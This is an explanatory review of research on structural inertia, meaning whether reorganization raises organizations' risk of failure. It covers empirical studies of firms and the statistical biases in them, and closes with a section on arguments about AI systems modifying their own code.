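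These gaps matter for the best-known result in favour of the theory. Among Finnish newspapers, the death rate jumped right after a change and then declined. In the cascade model, it should climb gradually during the reorganization as missed opportunities accumulate. Hannan and colleagues suggest that the observed pattern might be due entirely to study design. If the recorded change tends to come late in a cascade, for instance, researchers would start observing when the death rate is near its peak and see only the decline. That could be right, but it means the newspaper result no longer clearly supports the theory in its new form. Data on when cascades begin and end would settle the matter.

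Later work came closer to measuring viscosity. *Age-Related Structural Inertia* notes that the idea that organizations grow more rigid with age had not yet been precisely defined. It treats an organization's architecture as a list of features and defines the speed of change as the number of features that differ from one period to the next. A hospital that changes two of its rules in a year has a speed of two. An organization becomes more inert if its maximum possible speed falls as it ages.

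The paper applied the idea to data by reanalysing the patents of biotechnology firms that Sørensen and Stuart had studied in 2000. It used patent citations to locate each firm relative to the others, and found that older firms moved more slowly. This is indirect evidence about viscosity, because the patents show how fast a firm's inventions changed rather than how long its departments took to adjust to one another. A firm may also move slowly because its managers see no reason to move faster. The paper warns that what an organization offers to the outside world can be a poor guide to its internal architecture.

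Raveendran, in *Seeds of change*, examined the structure of firms more directly, using a hand-collected record of reorganizations among mobile phone makers. She argued that a firm's structure determines who works with whom, and therefore how long employees need to adjust their behaviour after a reorganization. From this she predicted that firms with some structures would reorganize again sooner than others, and she found what she calls "directional support" for this prediction. Her results concern the timing of the next reorganization, so they do not show whether firms with slower adjustment are more likely to fail, which is the cascade model's central prediction.

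## 2001 to 2006: tests on carmakers and Silicon Valley start-ups

The cascade model predicts that a change does more harm the more other changes it forces. Researchers in these years counted things that should matter if the prediction is right: how many products a firm launched at once, how many cars it built, and how many of its staff left after a change. They did not record the cascades themselves.

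### Several new products at once

Barnett and Freeman (2001), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, studied new products at American semiconductor manufacturers. They argued that a new product can give a firm a strategic advantage but also disrupts its work, especially when several arrive together. Their data supported both claims. Firms with many products, particularly innovative ones, were less likely to leave the market. Firms that introduced several products at once were temporarily more likely to leave it, and the increase could exceed 40 percent.

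One reason is that the adjustments a firm makes for one product interfere with those it makes for another. Two products launched together form one pair that can interfere, three form three pairs, and five form ten, so the disruption may grow faster than the number of launches. A firm that spread five launches over several years would end up with the same products and avoid much of the interference.

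The design separates process from content fairly well, because the number of products on sale measures the firm's new state and the number launched together measures the change. It does not show why firms launched products in bunches. Stanford News, reporting on an earlier version of the study, noted that some chip makers launched new products in desperation when they were close to failure, while others did so because a successful division had money to spend. The desperate launches would make launching look more dangerous than it is, and the well-funded ones would make it look safer. Large customers also pressed managers for more new products than their firms could comfortably produce, and Barnett thought that managers found these opportunities hard to refuse.

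### A century of American carmakers

After the 1996 study of carmakers, Carroll returned to the industry with Stanislav Dobrev and Tai-Young Kim. Their *Shifting Gears, Shifting Niches* (2003) used records of 2,197 American producers between 1885 and 1981, many of them small and short-lived. They counted a firm as dead if it disbanded, moved to another industry, or stopped making cars for reasons the sources did not explain. They treated mergers as censored.

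They measured core change by the power of a firm's engines. For each year, they found the midpoint of the horsepower range across all the firm's models. A firm whose cars ranged from 20 to 40 horsepower had a midpoint of 30. If it dropped its weakest models and sold only cars of 30 to 40 horsepower the next year, the midpoint moved to 35, which counted as a core change.

Such a shift may affect both the factory and the market. Dobrev and colleagues give the example of a smaller, less powerful car that Ford developed in the late 1930s to reach new customers. It was 600 pounds lighter than the regular Ford but only $36 cheaper to build, and the company abandoned it.

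By this measure, carmakers changed their core in 52 percent of the years observed, which is very often for something the 1984 theory treats as a major reorganization. The measure counts a gain of two horsepower the same as a move from light runabouts to luxury cars. Dobrev and colleagues also measured how far the midpoint had moved, which gave very similar estimates but fitted the data less well.

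Their model adjusted for a firm's output, its years in the industry, whether it had existed before it made cars, the number of competitors, the share of the largest producers, national income and economic depressions. It also adjusted for the breadth of the firm's engine range, its distance from the range of the four largest carmakers, and the number of rivals with overlapping ranges. These last three variables describe the position a firm had reached, so the coefficient for the shift should capture mainly the process effect.

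On average there was no harmful effect to be found. Carmakers that shifted their midpoint had about 0.88 times the death rate of those that did not, with a 95 percent range of roughly 0.76 to 1.02. An average increase of more than a few percent is therefore unlikely. The paper's abstract nonetheless claims support for the general prediction that core change raises the risk of failure. The support comes from a second model, in which the effect of a shift depends on the size of the firm and the breadth of its range:

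multiplier = exp(−0.33 + 0.22L − 0.014L² − 0.008W).

Here L is the natural logarithm of the number of cars built in a year, and W is the width of the engine range in horsepower. The table gives the death-rate multiplier for several kinds of firm.

| Cars built per year | All models equally powerful (W = 0) | Average range (W = 13) | Broad range (W = 67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
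| 50 | 1.37 | 1.24 | 0.80 |
| 2,600 | 1.71 | 1.54 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 1.42 | 1.28 | 0.83 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.04 | 0.94 | 0.61 |

The harm is greatest at about 2,600 cars a year. The paper's headline figure of 1.71 applies to a firm of that size with a horsepower range of zero. The figure is about 1.54 for a firm with an average range, and the harm disappears at a range of 67 horsepower. Few firms had a range that broad, though the very large ones usually had broader ranges than the rest.

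More than two-thirds of the observations come from firms that built 50 cars a year or fewer. A shift seems to have helped the smallest of them. Dobrev and colleagues mention that such firms often built cars to order in a garage or shop, where fitting a different engine may have been ordinary work rather than a reorganization. If so, the average over all firms is weak evidence of what happened in factories.

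Dobrev and colleagues argued that breadth protects a carmaker because a firm that already makes several kinds of car has practice in moving people and equipment between them. British motorcycle makers between 1895 and 1993 showed a similar pattern. Those with few products faced a higher risk of failure after adding more, while those with many faced a lower risk.

### Which predictions failed?

Dobrev and colleagues report that none of their paper's six numbered hypotheses failed. Three of them concerned survival. The first was that a shift does more harm in larger firms, because they are more complex. The second was that this pattern reverses among the very largest firms, which have the resources to absorb the disruption. The third was that breadth protects firms.

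The second is the weakest. The harm stops growing at 2,600 cars a year, a small output in an industry whose biggest producer built around five million. The statistical evidence for the reversal is also borderline, and it fell short of the usual 5 percent threshold in a further check by Dobrev and colleagues.

The other three hypotheses were about momentum. A firm that had shifted 17 times was about twice as likely to shift again as one that had never shifted. When the range of the four largest carmakers stayed where it was, firms that had never shifted became less than half as likely to do so, but a firm with 17 earlier shifts was almost as likely to shift as before, which made it more than four times as likely to shift as they were. Dobrev and colleagues inferred that experienced firms were shifting out of habit and misreading a market in which no change was needed. The habit was weaker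 in large firms and in those with broad ranges.

Each earlier shift also seemed to lower a firm's death rate by about 3 percent. This is consistent with firms getting better at changing, as Kelly and Amburgey had suggested about airlines. But a firm can record only one shift a year, so a carmaker with 17 shifts had lasted at least 17 years and was probably strong to begin with. The model adjusts only roughly for time in the industry, because it puts all firms older than seven years in one group.

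The study provides little evidence on whether the added risk from a change fades with time. Amburgey and colleagues had found that it did among Finnish newspapers, but among carmakers the time since a firm's last shift made no clear difference to its death rate. However, carmakers shifted so often that this time averaged only about two months, and few went long enough without a shift to show a recovery.

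Dobrev and colleagues recognized that carmakers in trouble might be more likely to change their engines. They estimated how likely each firm was to make a change and controlled for this in the failure model. The estimates for size and breadth barely changed, but the apparent benefit of experience was no longer statistically significant. This kind of correction works best when something affects whether a firm changes but not whether it fails, and here nearly the same variables predict both.

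### How founders planned to employ people

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies collected data on what happens to the people inside a firm during a change, which a carmaker's horsepower doesn't show. It covered 173 young technology firms in Silicon Valley, most of which made computer hardware, software, telecommunications equipment, medical technology or semiconductors. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) used these data to study how changes in the way a firm employed its staff affected the number who left.

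Interviewers asked each founder whether they had an organizational model in mind when they started the company, and asked the current chief executive whether they had one in mind now. Two researchers then classified the answers by what was meant to keep employees at the firm, how the firm chose them and how it controlled their work. These categories allow 36 combinations, but many of the founders' answers fell into five.

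| Model | What keeps employees | How the firm selects them | How it controls their work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Challenging work | Skills for the task at hand | Colleagues and shared culture |
| Star | Challenging work | Long-term potential | Professional independence |
| Commitment | Attachment to the firm ("love") | Fit with its values | Colleagues and shared culture |
| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Skills for a defined role | Formal rules |
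| Autocracy | Money | Skills for the task at hand | The boss's direct supervision |

About a third of the founders had an engineering model, the usual culture of Silicon Valley start-ups. Firms with a star model were common in medical technology and research, where many founders came from universities. About 30 percent of founders had ideas that did not fit any of the five models.

A change of model would count as a core change under the 1984 definition. Baron and colleagues measured how much the model had changed by counting the dimensions, out of three, on which the chief executive's answer differed from the founder's.

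### What happened to the staff

Of the 173 firms, 101 supplied usable figures for staff turnover, the percentage of employees who leave in a year. The figures covered the years 1991 to 1995, and turnover averaged about 13 percent. Baron and colleagues analysed its square root, because a few firms had very high values. Their simplest estimate, from 93 firms, was

√(turnover) = 2.594 + 0.660 × (number of dimensions changed).

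Squaring both sides gives a typical turnover of 6.7 percent for a firm that kept its founder's model and 20.9 percent for one that changed it on all three dimensions. The difference is about 14 points. Baron and colleagues reported 3.92 points because they squared the difference between the two square roots instead of subtracting one percentage from the other. If these rates lasted for four years and applied equally to everyone, the firm that kept its model would retain about 76 percent of its original staff, and the firm that changed it would retain about 39 percent.

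The estimate hardly changed when Baron and colleagues adjusted for the firm's size, age, industry, venture capital and changes of chief executive. Employee turnover was also higher in years when the chief executive changed, but most of this difference disappeared once the model included the change of blueprint. Employees seem to have reacted more to the new terms of employment that often came with a new chief executive than to the change of leader itself.

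The firms did not report which employees had left, but they did report how long their current employees had been there. With turnover held constant, for each dimension a firm changed, the share of employees who had joined in the last six months was about 5 percentage points higher, and the share who had stayed for five years or more was about 4.6 points lower. Baron and colleagues concluded that long-serving employees had left in disproportionate numbers. They also found that higher turnover harmed the firms' later performance, measured by revenue growth.

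Nobody recorded when a firm changed its model, so some firms may have changed it because too many people were already leaving. Founders were also recalling their original intentions years later, and in many firms the two interviews were with different people. Where a founder was still chief executive, 57 percent of firms showed no change on any dimension, against 23 percent where someone else had taken over. Part of the measured change may therefore be a difference of opinion between two managers rather than a change in how the firm treated its staff.

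### Broken routines or broken expectations?

In 1984 Hannan and Freeman blamed the harm mainly on broken routines. The Stanford studies tested a second explanation, that a core change does harm because it violates what employees, investors, customers and potential job applicants expect of the organization. Ecologists call these expectations the organization's identity.

Baron and colleagues give the example of some American health care organizations that began to evaluate and pay physicians according to how many patients they saw. The doctors did not have to learn new medicine, but the change conflicted with what they believed their job was, and some of them tried to form unions. Similarly, a scientist at a star firm may fully understand new formal procedures and still resign because of them. Employees can repair a broken routine through practice, but practice alone does not restore a promise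 that the firm has withdrawn.

In 2006 Hannan and Baron, joined by Greta Hsu and Özgecan Koçak, extended the project to the start-ups' survival. *Organizational Identities and the Hazard of Change* reported that firms that altered their founders' blueprints were more likely to fail. Many healthy firms can withstand staff turnover, so this finding makes the turnover results more relevant to inertia theory.

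If expectations explain the harm from a change, the harm should be greatest where they were clear and strong. Baron and colleagues therefore predicted that firms would lose more people by abandoning one of the five models than by changing a blueprint that had never been coherent. They also expected the commitment and star models to be the most dangerous to abandon, because early employees of such firms often had personal ties to the founder. The table converts their estimates into typical turnover, using 6.7 percent as the turnover of a comparable firm that kept its model.

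| Change | Number of firms | Typical yearly turnover |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 6.7% |
| From commitment or star to no clear model | 5 | 14.4% |
| From one of the other three models to no clear model | 10 | 8.4% |
| From one unclear or partly clear blueprint to another | 8 | 14.4% |
| From engineering or no clear model to bureaucracy | 16 | 10.5% |
| From star to bureaucracy | 1 | 18.8% |
| From bureaucracy to engineering | 1 | 1.2% |

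Firms that gave up a commitment or star model lost more employees than those that gave up one of the other three, as the identity explanation predicts. But firms that moved between two unclear blueprints lost just as many, although their employees should have had fewer settled expectations to disappoint. Baron and colleagues suggest that these firms suffered the disruption of a change without gaining a consistent model. That may be right, but it explains the losses by the process and content of the change, without relying on identity.

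The most striking contrasts are in the last two rows, where adopting bureaucracy seems to do harm and abandoning it seems to help. Each of these rows describes a single firm observed for three years. The standard errors are very small, but we can't tell from one firm how others would fare after the same change.

The departure of long-serving employees does not show which explanation is right either. They had joined under the founder's promises, so they had the most reason to feel that the firm had broken those promises. But they had also spent the longest learning the old routines, and had the most to relearn. Baron and colleagues tested a different rival hypothesis, that recent recruits would leave because an outdated reputation had attracted them to the firm. The data count against that hypothesis but do not distinguish between the other two.

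One kind of harm may also lead to the other. If experienced engineers resign because they dislike the new terms, the firm loses their knowledge of how its products work, and those who stay have to rebuild the routines. A study that measured only failure could not then show whether the damage began with expectations or with the work itself.

To separate the effect of changing routines from the effect of changing what employees or buyers expect, a study would need firms that changed only one of them. A firm might replace its production software but keep its terms of employment, or end a promise of job security while everyone went on doing the same work. The carmaker data do not offer this comparison, because a shift in engine power can change both the factory's routines and buyers' idea of the brand, and Dobrev and colleagues had no record of what buyers thought. The Silicon Valley data come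 closer, since the blueprints describe terms of employment and not the technical work, but a move from professional independence to formal rules changes how people work as well as the terms they were promised.

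## 2007 to 2026: how much of the effect is caused by the change itself

In the earlier studies, newspapers, carmakers and start-ups chose whether to change. Organizations that choose to change may already differ from the others in their risk of failure, so a high death rate after a change could come from the change or from whatever led to it. For example, troubled firms may change more often than healthy ones. The data can also be misleading because firms that die early have no time to change, and because fragile firms die first, which makes the remaining firms seem to be getting safer.

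### Which firms reorganize?

In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 firms are healthy and have a 5 percent chance of failing within the year, while the other 200 are in trouble and have a 25 percent chance. Reorganizing does not change any firm's chance of failing. The table shows the failure rates a researcher would find without knowing which firms were in trouble.

| Who reorganizes | Failure rate, reorganized firms | Failure rate, other firms |
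|---|---|---|
| 10% of healthy firms, 50% of troubled ones | 16% | 7% |
| 50% of healthy firms, 10% of troubled ones | 6% | 11% |

A harmless reorganization seems to more than double the risk of failure in the first row and to cut it almost by half in the second. Rescue attempts probably resemble the first row and expansions the second, so the bias can either exaggerate the harm of reorganizing or hide it.

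Beck and colleagues showed how large this error can be, using a survey of new businesses in and around Munich. In the spring of 1990, interviewers asked 1,849 founders how many people their firms had employed each year since 1985 or 1986, and when the firms had made certain changes. Beck and colleagues estimated the effect of each change on employment growth in two ways. An ordinary regression compares firms with one another. A fixed-effects regression compares each firm only with itself, before and after the change, which removes lasting differences in growth between firms.

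The table gives the estimated effects on yearly growth, roughly in percentage points.

| Change | Firms that made it | Ordinary estimate | Fixed-effects estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger premises | 17% | +10.2 | −1.9 |
| New location | 15% | +5.1 | −2.4 |
| More equity | 14% | +8.3 | −1.0 |
| New legal form | 5% | +5.6 | 0.0 |
| New chief executive | 6% | −0.2 | −10.7 |

The first four changes seem to help growth in the ordinary estimates, but the benefit disappears in estimates that compare each firm only with itself. Growing firms rent larger premises and raise more capital, so growth had caused the changes. Replacing the chief executive has no effect in the ordinary estimate but a large, statistically significant harmful effect in the within-firm estimate.

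Beck and colleagues read this as support for Hannan and Freeman, because they count a new chief executive as a core change and the other four as peripheral. But Singh and Lumsden had classified the chief executive as peripheral, and by that classification the same result would count against the theory. The firms were also tiny, with an average of 2.2 employees in their first year, so replacing the head may mean replacing half the staff. The estimates for the peripheral changes are also too imprecise to rule out some harm. For a new location, the 95 percent range runs from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 2.

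Fixed effects remove only differences that stay constant. If a firm moves to larger premises after an unusually good year, its growth will probably fall back anyway, as with Greve's radio stations, and the move will look worse than it was. If a firm replaces its chief executive after one bad year, its growth will probably recover anyway, and the replacement will look better than it was. But if the firm was in a lasting decline, its growth would have been lower afterwards even without the replacement, and the estimate of 10.7 points would be too high.

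A more serious limitation for inertia theory is that the method cannot estimate how a change affects a firm's risk of death. It compares each firm before and after the change, and a firm has a growth rate every year but dies only once. Beck and colleagues note that the alternative methods for survival data depend on untestable assumptions. In ordinary regressions on the Munich firms, all five changes seemed to lower the death rate, but Beck and colleagues thought these estimates were very probably biased too.

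### Only survivors have time to change

In another invented example, 1,000 firms each have a 10 percent chance of dying every year. Half of those that reach age five then reorganize, which has no effect on their risk. About 590 firms reach age five, so 295 reorganize, and 174 of those (59 percent) are still alive at age ten. The other 705 firms never reorganize, and 174 of them (25 percent) reach age ten. A simple comparison makes reorganizing appear to improve survival, because every firm that died before age five counts as one that never reorganized.

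This error always makes change look safer than it is. Researchers can avoid most of it by treating each firm as unchanged until the day it changes, which is standard in models of death rates. Some error remains if the records leave out unfinished changes.

The Munich growth estimates have a similar gap. A firm that replaced its chief executive and closed a few months later has no growth figure for the following year. The estimates therefore leave out the replacements that ended worst, so the true harm may be greater than the estimated loss of growth.

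### Fragile firms die first

A population's death rate can fall even if no firm in it becomes safer. Suppose half of a group of new firms are robust, with a constant death rate of 2 percent a year, and half are fragile, with a constant rate of 30 percent. The group's death rate is 16 percent in the first year. It falls to about 6 percent after five years and about 3 percent after ten, because nearly all the fragile firms are gone. A researcher who could not tell the two kinds apart would find a liability of newness.

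The same process can make the harm from a change seem to fade. The next table compares this group with an identical one in which every firm reorganizes at the start. Reorganizing permanently doubles each firm's death rate, to 4 percent for robust firms and 60 percent for fragile ones.

| Year | Death rate, no change | Death rate, after reorganizing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% | 32.0% |
| 2 | 13.7% | 20.5% |
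| 3 | 11.5% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 9.5% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 5.6% |

By the fourth year, the firms that reorganized seem safer than the others, although each is still twice as likely to fail as it would have been without reorganizing. The estimated harm is correct in the first year and too low after that.

This weakens the best evidence for the clock reset, which comes from the Finnish newspapers. Their death rate jumped immediately after a change and then fell. The fall could mean that the newspapers recovered or that the fragile ones closed first. The jump is harder to explain by fragile newspapers closing first, so the data support the claim that change is dangerous better than the claim that the danger passes.

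### Does one change lead to another?

Lasting differences between organizations could also explain the momentum that earlier studies found. For example, half of all newspapers might have a 30 percent chance of changing printers in any year, and the other half a 5 percent chance. About 26 percent of those that changed in the first year would then change in the second, compared with about 16 percent of the others. Changing once appears to make a newspaper more likely to change again, even though no newspaper's chance of changing has altered.

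Beck and colleagues also doubted momentum on theoretical grounds. They argued that a change should correct something that was not working well, and so leave less need for another. They tested this on three sets of records. The first covered 246 personnel rules of a German bank from 1970 to 1988, and the second covered 79 quality-control rules of an international manufacturer from 1992 to 2000. The third showed when Viennese newspapers changed printers or the number of issues a week between 1918 and 1938. In the bank and the manufacturer, the units that changed were single rules within one organization.

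The table uses their estimates to show how doubling the number of earlier changes affects the odds of another. A value above 1 means momentum.

| Kind of change | Number of changes | Ordinary estimate | Fixed-effects estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's personnel rules | 655 | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Manufacturer's quality rules | 99 | 1.05 | 0.44 |
| Newspapers' issues per week | 61 | 1.37 | 0.47 |
| Newspapers' printers | 90 | 1.10 | 0.56 |

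The ordinary estimates show the usual momentum, though only those for the bank's rules and the newspapers' issues are statistically significant. All four change sign when fixed effects are added. *Momentum or deceleration?* (Beck, Brüderl and Woywode, 2008), the published version of this research, reported the same reversal and concluded that organizations become less likely to change as their changes accumulate.

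But fixed effects can produce this reversal by themselves. Suppose 100 identical newspapers each have an even chance of changing printers in each of two years, regardless of what they did before. On average, 25 never change, 50 change once and 25 change in both years. The fixed-effects method uses only the 50 that change once, because it compares years with a change to years without one in the same newspaper. None of these 50 change again after a first change, because the newspapers that do are excluded. The method therefore wrongly finds that one change prevents the next.

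In this example, the method also makes age seem to increase change, because 25 of the 50 newspapers change in the first year and all of the other 25 change in the second. Beck and colleagues' fixed-effects estimates show the same combination of fewer changes after earlier ones and more at higher ages. The error shrinks with longer records and more changes, but the manufacturer's rules and the newspapers that changed at all did so only about twice each. The bank's rules averaged between four and five changes, so that result is less exposed to the problem, but a 96 percent cut in the odds is hard to believe.

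The reversal is therefore weak evidence that organizations become less likely to change again as they gain experience with change. Beck and colleagues' criticism of the older studies is stronger, because unrecorded differences between organizations could have produced the momentum those studies found. If those differences explain most of the momentum, one reorganization is less likely to set off others, and organizations rarely face the repeated disruption that would make change most dangerous.

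### What if age brings no protection?

A clock reset can harm an old organization only if age had made it safer. Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos (2011), in *Founding Condition, Learning and Organizational Life Chances*, proposed a model in which an organization is protected by its capital, including money, materials and social ties, rather than by age itself. In the model, the death rate falls as this capital grows and rises as it shrinks.

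The conditions at founding then determine how the risk of failure changes with age. Suppose a brewpub opens with $100,000. It loses $30,000 in its first year, $20,000 in the second and $10,000 in the third, and breaks even in the fourth. After that, its staff have learned the trade and it makes a growing profit. Its risk of failure rises for three years, stays level for a year and then falls, a pattern called the liability of adolescence. If a brewpub is profitable from the first month, its risk falls from the start, as Stinchcombe expected.

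In the 2011 version, learning made organizations better and better at serving their customers, so the oldest ones could hardly become more fragile. Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos (2015), in *Organizational Obsolescence, Drifting Tastes and Age Dependence in Organizational Life Chances*, changed this by separating what an organization offers from how well it delivers it:

appeal = fit with customers' tastes × quality of delivery, where quality lies between 0 and 1.

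To use invented numbers, if a brewpub's beer has a fit of 100, improving its quality of delivery from 0.4 to 0.9 raises its appeal from 40 to 90. If tastes then move away from its beer and the fit drops to 40, even perfect delivery gives an appeal of only 40. The brewpub starts to lose money, and its death rate rises again. In Le Mens and colleagues' theory, this can happen even if competition does not increase. They fitted a model of this kind to data on American microbreweries and brewpubs and found that brewpubs become obsolete.

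In this model, a reorganization is dangerous to the extent that it uses up capital. If the brewpub has $70,000 and spends $30,000 on a reorganization, it is back at $40,000, its most dangerous point so far. The same expense would barely affect another brewpub of the same age with $500,000. If reorganizing instead reset the clock, both would face the risk of a new brewpub. Recovery would also differ, because in the capital model the added risk lasts until the organization has earned the money back.

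If changing tastes have raised a brewpub's death rate above that of a new brewpub, a complete reset would lower it. If older organizations only seem to be protected by their age because the fragile ones died early, a reorganization has no such protection to remove. It could still be dangerous because of the disruption while it lasts, as Hannan and Freeman claim in their fourth theorem.

*Age-Related Structural Inertia*, which the same three theorists also published in 2015, suggests a way to keep the reset. It proposes replacing an organization's age with an internal clock that measures how much experience its members have with its current structure. For example, if everyone at a firm has worked under the same rules for eight years and the firm replaces half of them, their average experience falls to four years and the clock goes back halfway. This would let researchers predict partial resets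 before they look at which organizations failed. But the paper acknowledges that its theory gives no coherent answer about how such a change affects performance.

### Why older firms may move more slowly

In the paper's model, people resist changing an arrangement more strongly the longer they have worked under it, so an organization might grow more rigid even as people come and go. If everyone at a firm starts when it opens, and a fifth of the staff leave and are replaced each year, the average length of service is about 0.8 years after one year and 2.7 years after five, and it approaches a limit of four years. If half leave each year, the limit is one year. Firms with high turnover should therefore stay more adaptable.

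In the model, resistance slows change, so the arrangements get older and people become even more attached to them. A firm that changes less than it could for a single year will change more slowly in every later year than it otherwise would have. The paper does not advise firms to change constantly, because a change can also move a firm away from what its customers want.

Its patent test covers 61 biotechnology firms between 1987 and 1994. A patent's position is given by the technical subclasses of the earlier patents it cites, and a firm's speed is the distance its collection of patents moves in a year. Speed falls by about 3.3 subclasses between the ages of five and ten when each firm is compared with itself, but the difference is about 1.1 when firms of different ages are compared in the same year.

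Comparing each firm with itself adds to the earlier theory, because the early death of flexible firms cannot explain why a single firm slows down. But within one firm, age and calendar year advance together, so an industry-wide slowdown would look like an effect of age. This may be one reason the within-firm estimate is three times as large as the other.

The measure of speed also tends to fall as a firm accumulates patents, because it averages over all its patents, including old ones that have not moved. If a firm with five patents adds five new ones, each six subclasses away from the nearest old patent, its speed is 3. If a firm with 45 patents adds the same five, its speed is only 0.6. The paper adjusts for the number of patents, but only with a straight line, which fits this pattern poorly. It reports that other ways of calculating speed give the same main result, so the formula is unlikely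 to explain the whole result.

### How firms choose their changes

Older firms may also do worse after a change because they choose worse changes. In *Why Are Firms Rigid?*, de Figueiredo, Rawley and Rider (2015) studied 2,814 hedge fund firms between 1994 and 2005. They considered three possible reasons why older firms launched new funds less often than younger ones, and worked out what each would imply about the firms that did launch a fund.

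| Why older firms launch fewer funds | Expected result for older firms that launch one |
|---|---|
| Investors are harder to persuade | Better past performance than younger firms |
| Launching costs them more | Only their best ideas go ahead, so the new funds do better before those costs |
| Internal politics decides which ideas go ahead | Weak ideas with powerful supporters go ahead, so the new funds do worse |

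Older firms performed worse than younger ones both before and after launching a new fund, and de Figueiredo and colleagues concluded that politics was the main obstacle. This conclusion depends on old and young firms having equally good ideas. If older firms have worse ideas, their new funds would do worse even without politics.

Performance before the launch matters for inertia theory because a researcher who measured only what happened afterwards might have blamed the launch for a weakness that the older firms already had. All the firms compared had launched funds, so the comparison does not show whether launching one did any harm. If the politics explanation is right, the problem is the content of the changes that older firms choose, whereas the clock reset is about the process of changing.

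Raveendran's study of mobile phone makers suggests another reason why reorganizations are hard to compare. Companies organized by function, such as research or sales, tended to move toward units for particular products or markets, and the reverse also happened. She argues that every structure has weaknesses that eventually lead managers to replace it. If so, a firm that has just reorganized was probably suffering from the weaknesses of its old structure, and researchers should compare it with firms that had the same structure for as long. Such comparisons are difficult in this industry. LG Electronics reorganized nine times and Nokia eight times between 2002 and 2012, so neither had a long quiet period to serve as a baseline.

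### Reorganizations that nobody chose

Matching each reorganized firm with a similar one that did not reorganize helps only if the records show what made the first firm change. A reorganization forced from outside would avoid much of this problem. Suppose a law requires every charity in one region to replace its system of authority, while a neighbouring region has no such law. Before the law, 4 percent of charities close each year in both regions. Afterwards, 7 percent close in the first region and 5 percent in the second. The first region's rate would probably have risen by one percentage point anyway, as the second region's did, so the estimated effect of the law is two percentage points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

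The method also works for studying survival. A charity can close only once, so researchers can compare the closure rate of a region's charities before and after the law. The law requires healthy and troubled charities alike to reorganize, and the closure rate includes those that close during the attempt. The studies of newspapers, carmakers and start-ups had no comparable event.

Even a forced reorganization would not separate the effect of the process of changing from the effect of the change's content, because the new system of authority might be worse than the old one. Managers may also put less effort into a change they did not want, so the result could overstate the danger of reorganizations that managers plan themselves. Data on charities founded under the new system would help with the first problem. If those charities did as well as the old ones had before the law, the extra closures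 would probably come from the process of changing.

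## From 2008: the argument that an AI system should avoid restructuring itself

The studies of firms leave open how much of the harm the reorganization itself causes. Writers on AI reached a similar question by asking what a machine that can rewrite its own program would have reason to do with that ability.

### Reasons to change and reasons for care

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the best-known answer in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that advanced goal-seeking systems of any design will tend to improve themselves and study how they work, unless their designers counteract these tendencies. He explained why in a short talk the same year, which he later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A change to a system's own software affects everything the system does afterwards. A faster algorithm permanently improves its performance, but a change that subtly alters its goals does lasting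 damage, judged by its current goals. A chess program that rewrites itself might win more games for years, or it might start counting draws as wins and stop trying to win. Omohundro called self-modification "very sensitive" and expected systems to deliberate carefully before attempting it.

Omohundro did not expect AI systems to refuse to modify themselves. He thought that even a system built to feel revulsion at editing its own code would find a way around this, for instance by building a second agent to do the improved computation. In a talk in November 2007, he had said that a rational agent weighs the burden of making a change against the chances that it turns out well or badly, and will probably make the change if the burden is very small and there is some benefit. Structural inertia theory is largely the claim that this burden is much greater than a planner would expect.

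In Omohundro's example, the system survives the change but then pursues the wrong goals, which is a content effect. Hannan and Freeman were concerned with the process effect, in which reorganizing can destroy an organization even if the new structure would be better. A system can guard against adopting the wrong goals by checking what the new design will aim at, but that check doesn't make the transition safer.

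The philosopher Peter Suber had come closer to describing the process effect in *Saving Machines From Themselves* (2002). He mainly asked whether people may ethically stop a machine, for its own good, from experimenting on itself, but he also explained why such experiments are risky. A machine can edit its code with perfect precision long before it understands what an edit will do. It could probably work out how to enlarge its memory, but it would need trial and error to make its jokes funnier, and Suber compared this to trial and error in brain surgery. One misplaced parenthesis might leave the machine unable to understand the damage or undo it.

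*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) models an agent that can modify itself. If the agent makes suboptimal decisions, its alignment with its original goals can deteriorate exponentially as it keeps modifying itself. If its only weakness is inaccurate knowledge, this does not happen. The inertia argument relies on incomplete self-knowledge, so it may give an agent more reason to fear a breakdown than a drift in its goals.

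### Does software become harder to change?

In *Why Does Software Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson suggests why old systems in particular should be hard to restructure. He distinguishes a system's content, which its builders can change without changing the rest, from its architecture, which they can't. The more content people have fitted to an architecture, the harder the architecture is to change. In a hospital's database, for example, a new patient's record is content, while the format of the patient number is architecture because the billing and pharmacy programs rely on it.

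In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson applies the idea to brains, firms and machine-learning systems. He says that training them in one subject usually makes it harder to train them in a very different one. He doubts that a superintelligence could keep improving itself forever, because he thinks people who imagine one have not considered this kind of decay.

The computer scientist Daniel Lemire disagreed in *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?* (2015). He argued that old software fails mostly because people stop maintaining it. Programmers have patched the Linux operating system and the Apache web server heavily for decades, and in his view Linux is now far more flexible than when it began. The discussion under Lemire's post compares a long-lived AI to the Ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced every plank one by one. Such a system could renew all its code without one large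 reorganization.

Hanson replied that systems like Linux grow old and large because their core architecture does not change. That may be true, but the claim can't be tested unless someone says in advance which parts of Linux are its architecture. Ecologists had the same problem with the organizational core. Replacing a system piece by piece also works only while each new piece fits the ones it connects to. If the hospital changes the format of its patient numbers, it has to change the billing and pharmacy programs at about the same time.

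Hanson also disagrees with the 1984 theory about the effects of aging. Hannan and Freeman thought that organizations become more rigid and less likely to fail as they age, whereas Hanson thinks that adaptive systems become more rigid and more fragile. If he is right, a system that will eventually need a new architecture should change early, because the change gets harder every year. He concedes in *Entrenchit Happens* that there is little evidence for this from firms, because they rise and fall so randomly that it is hard to tell whether they suffer from internal damage.

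### Organizations made of AI agents

Organization theorists have long borrowed from AI, as *Organizations as artificial intelligences* (2024) describes. More recently, designers of groups of AI agents have borrowed from organization theory. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) argues that a group of agents becomes reliable through its structure rather than the training of each member, because each agent can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, much as a manager can attend to only part of a firm.

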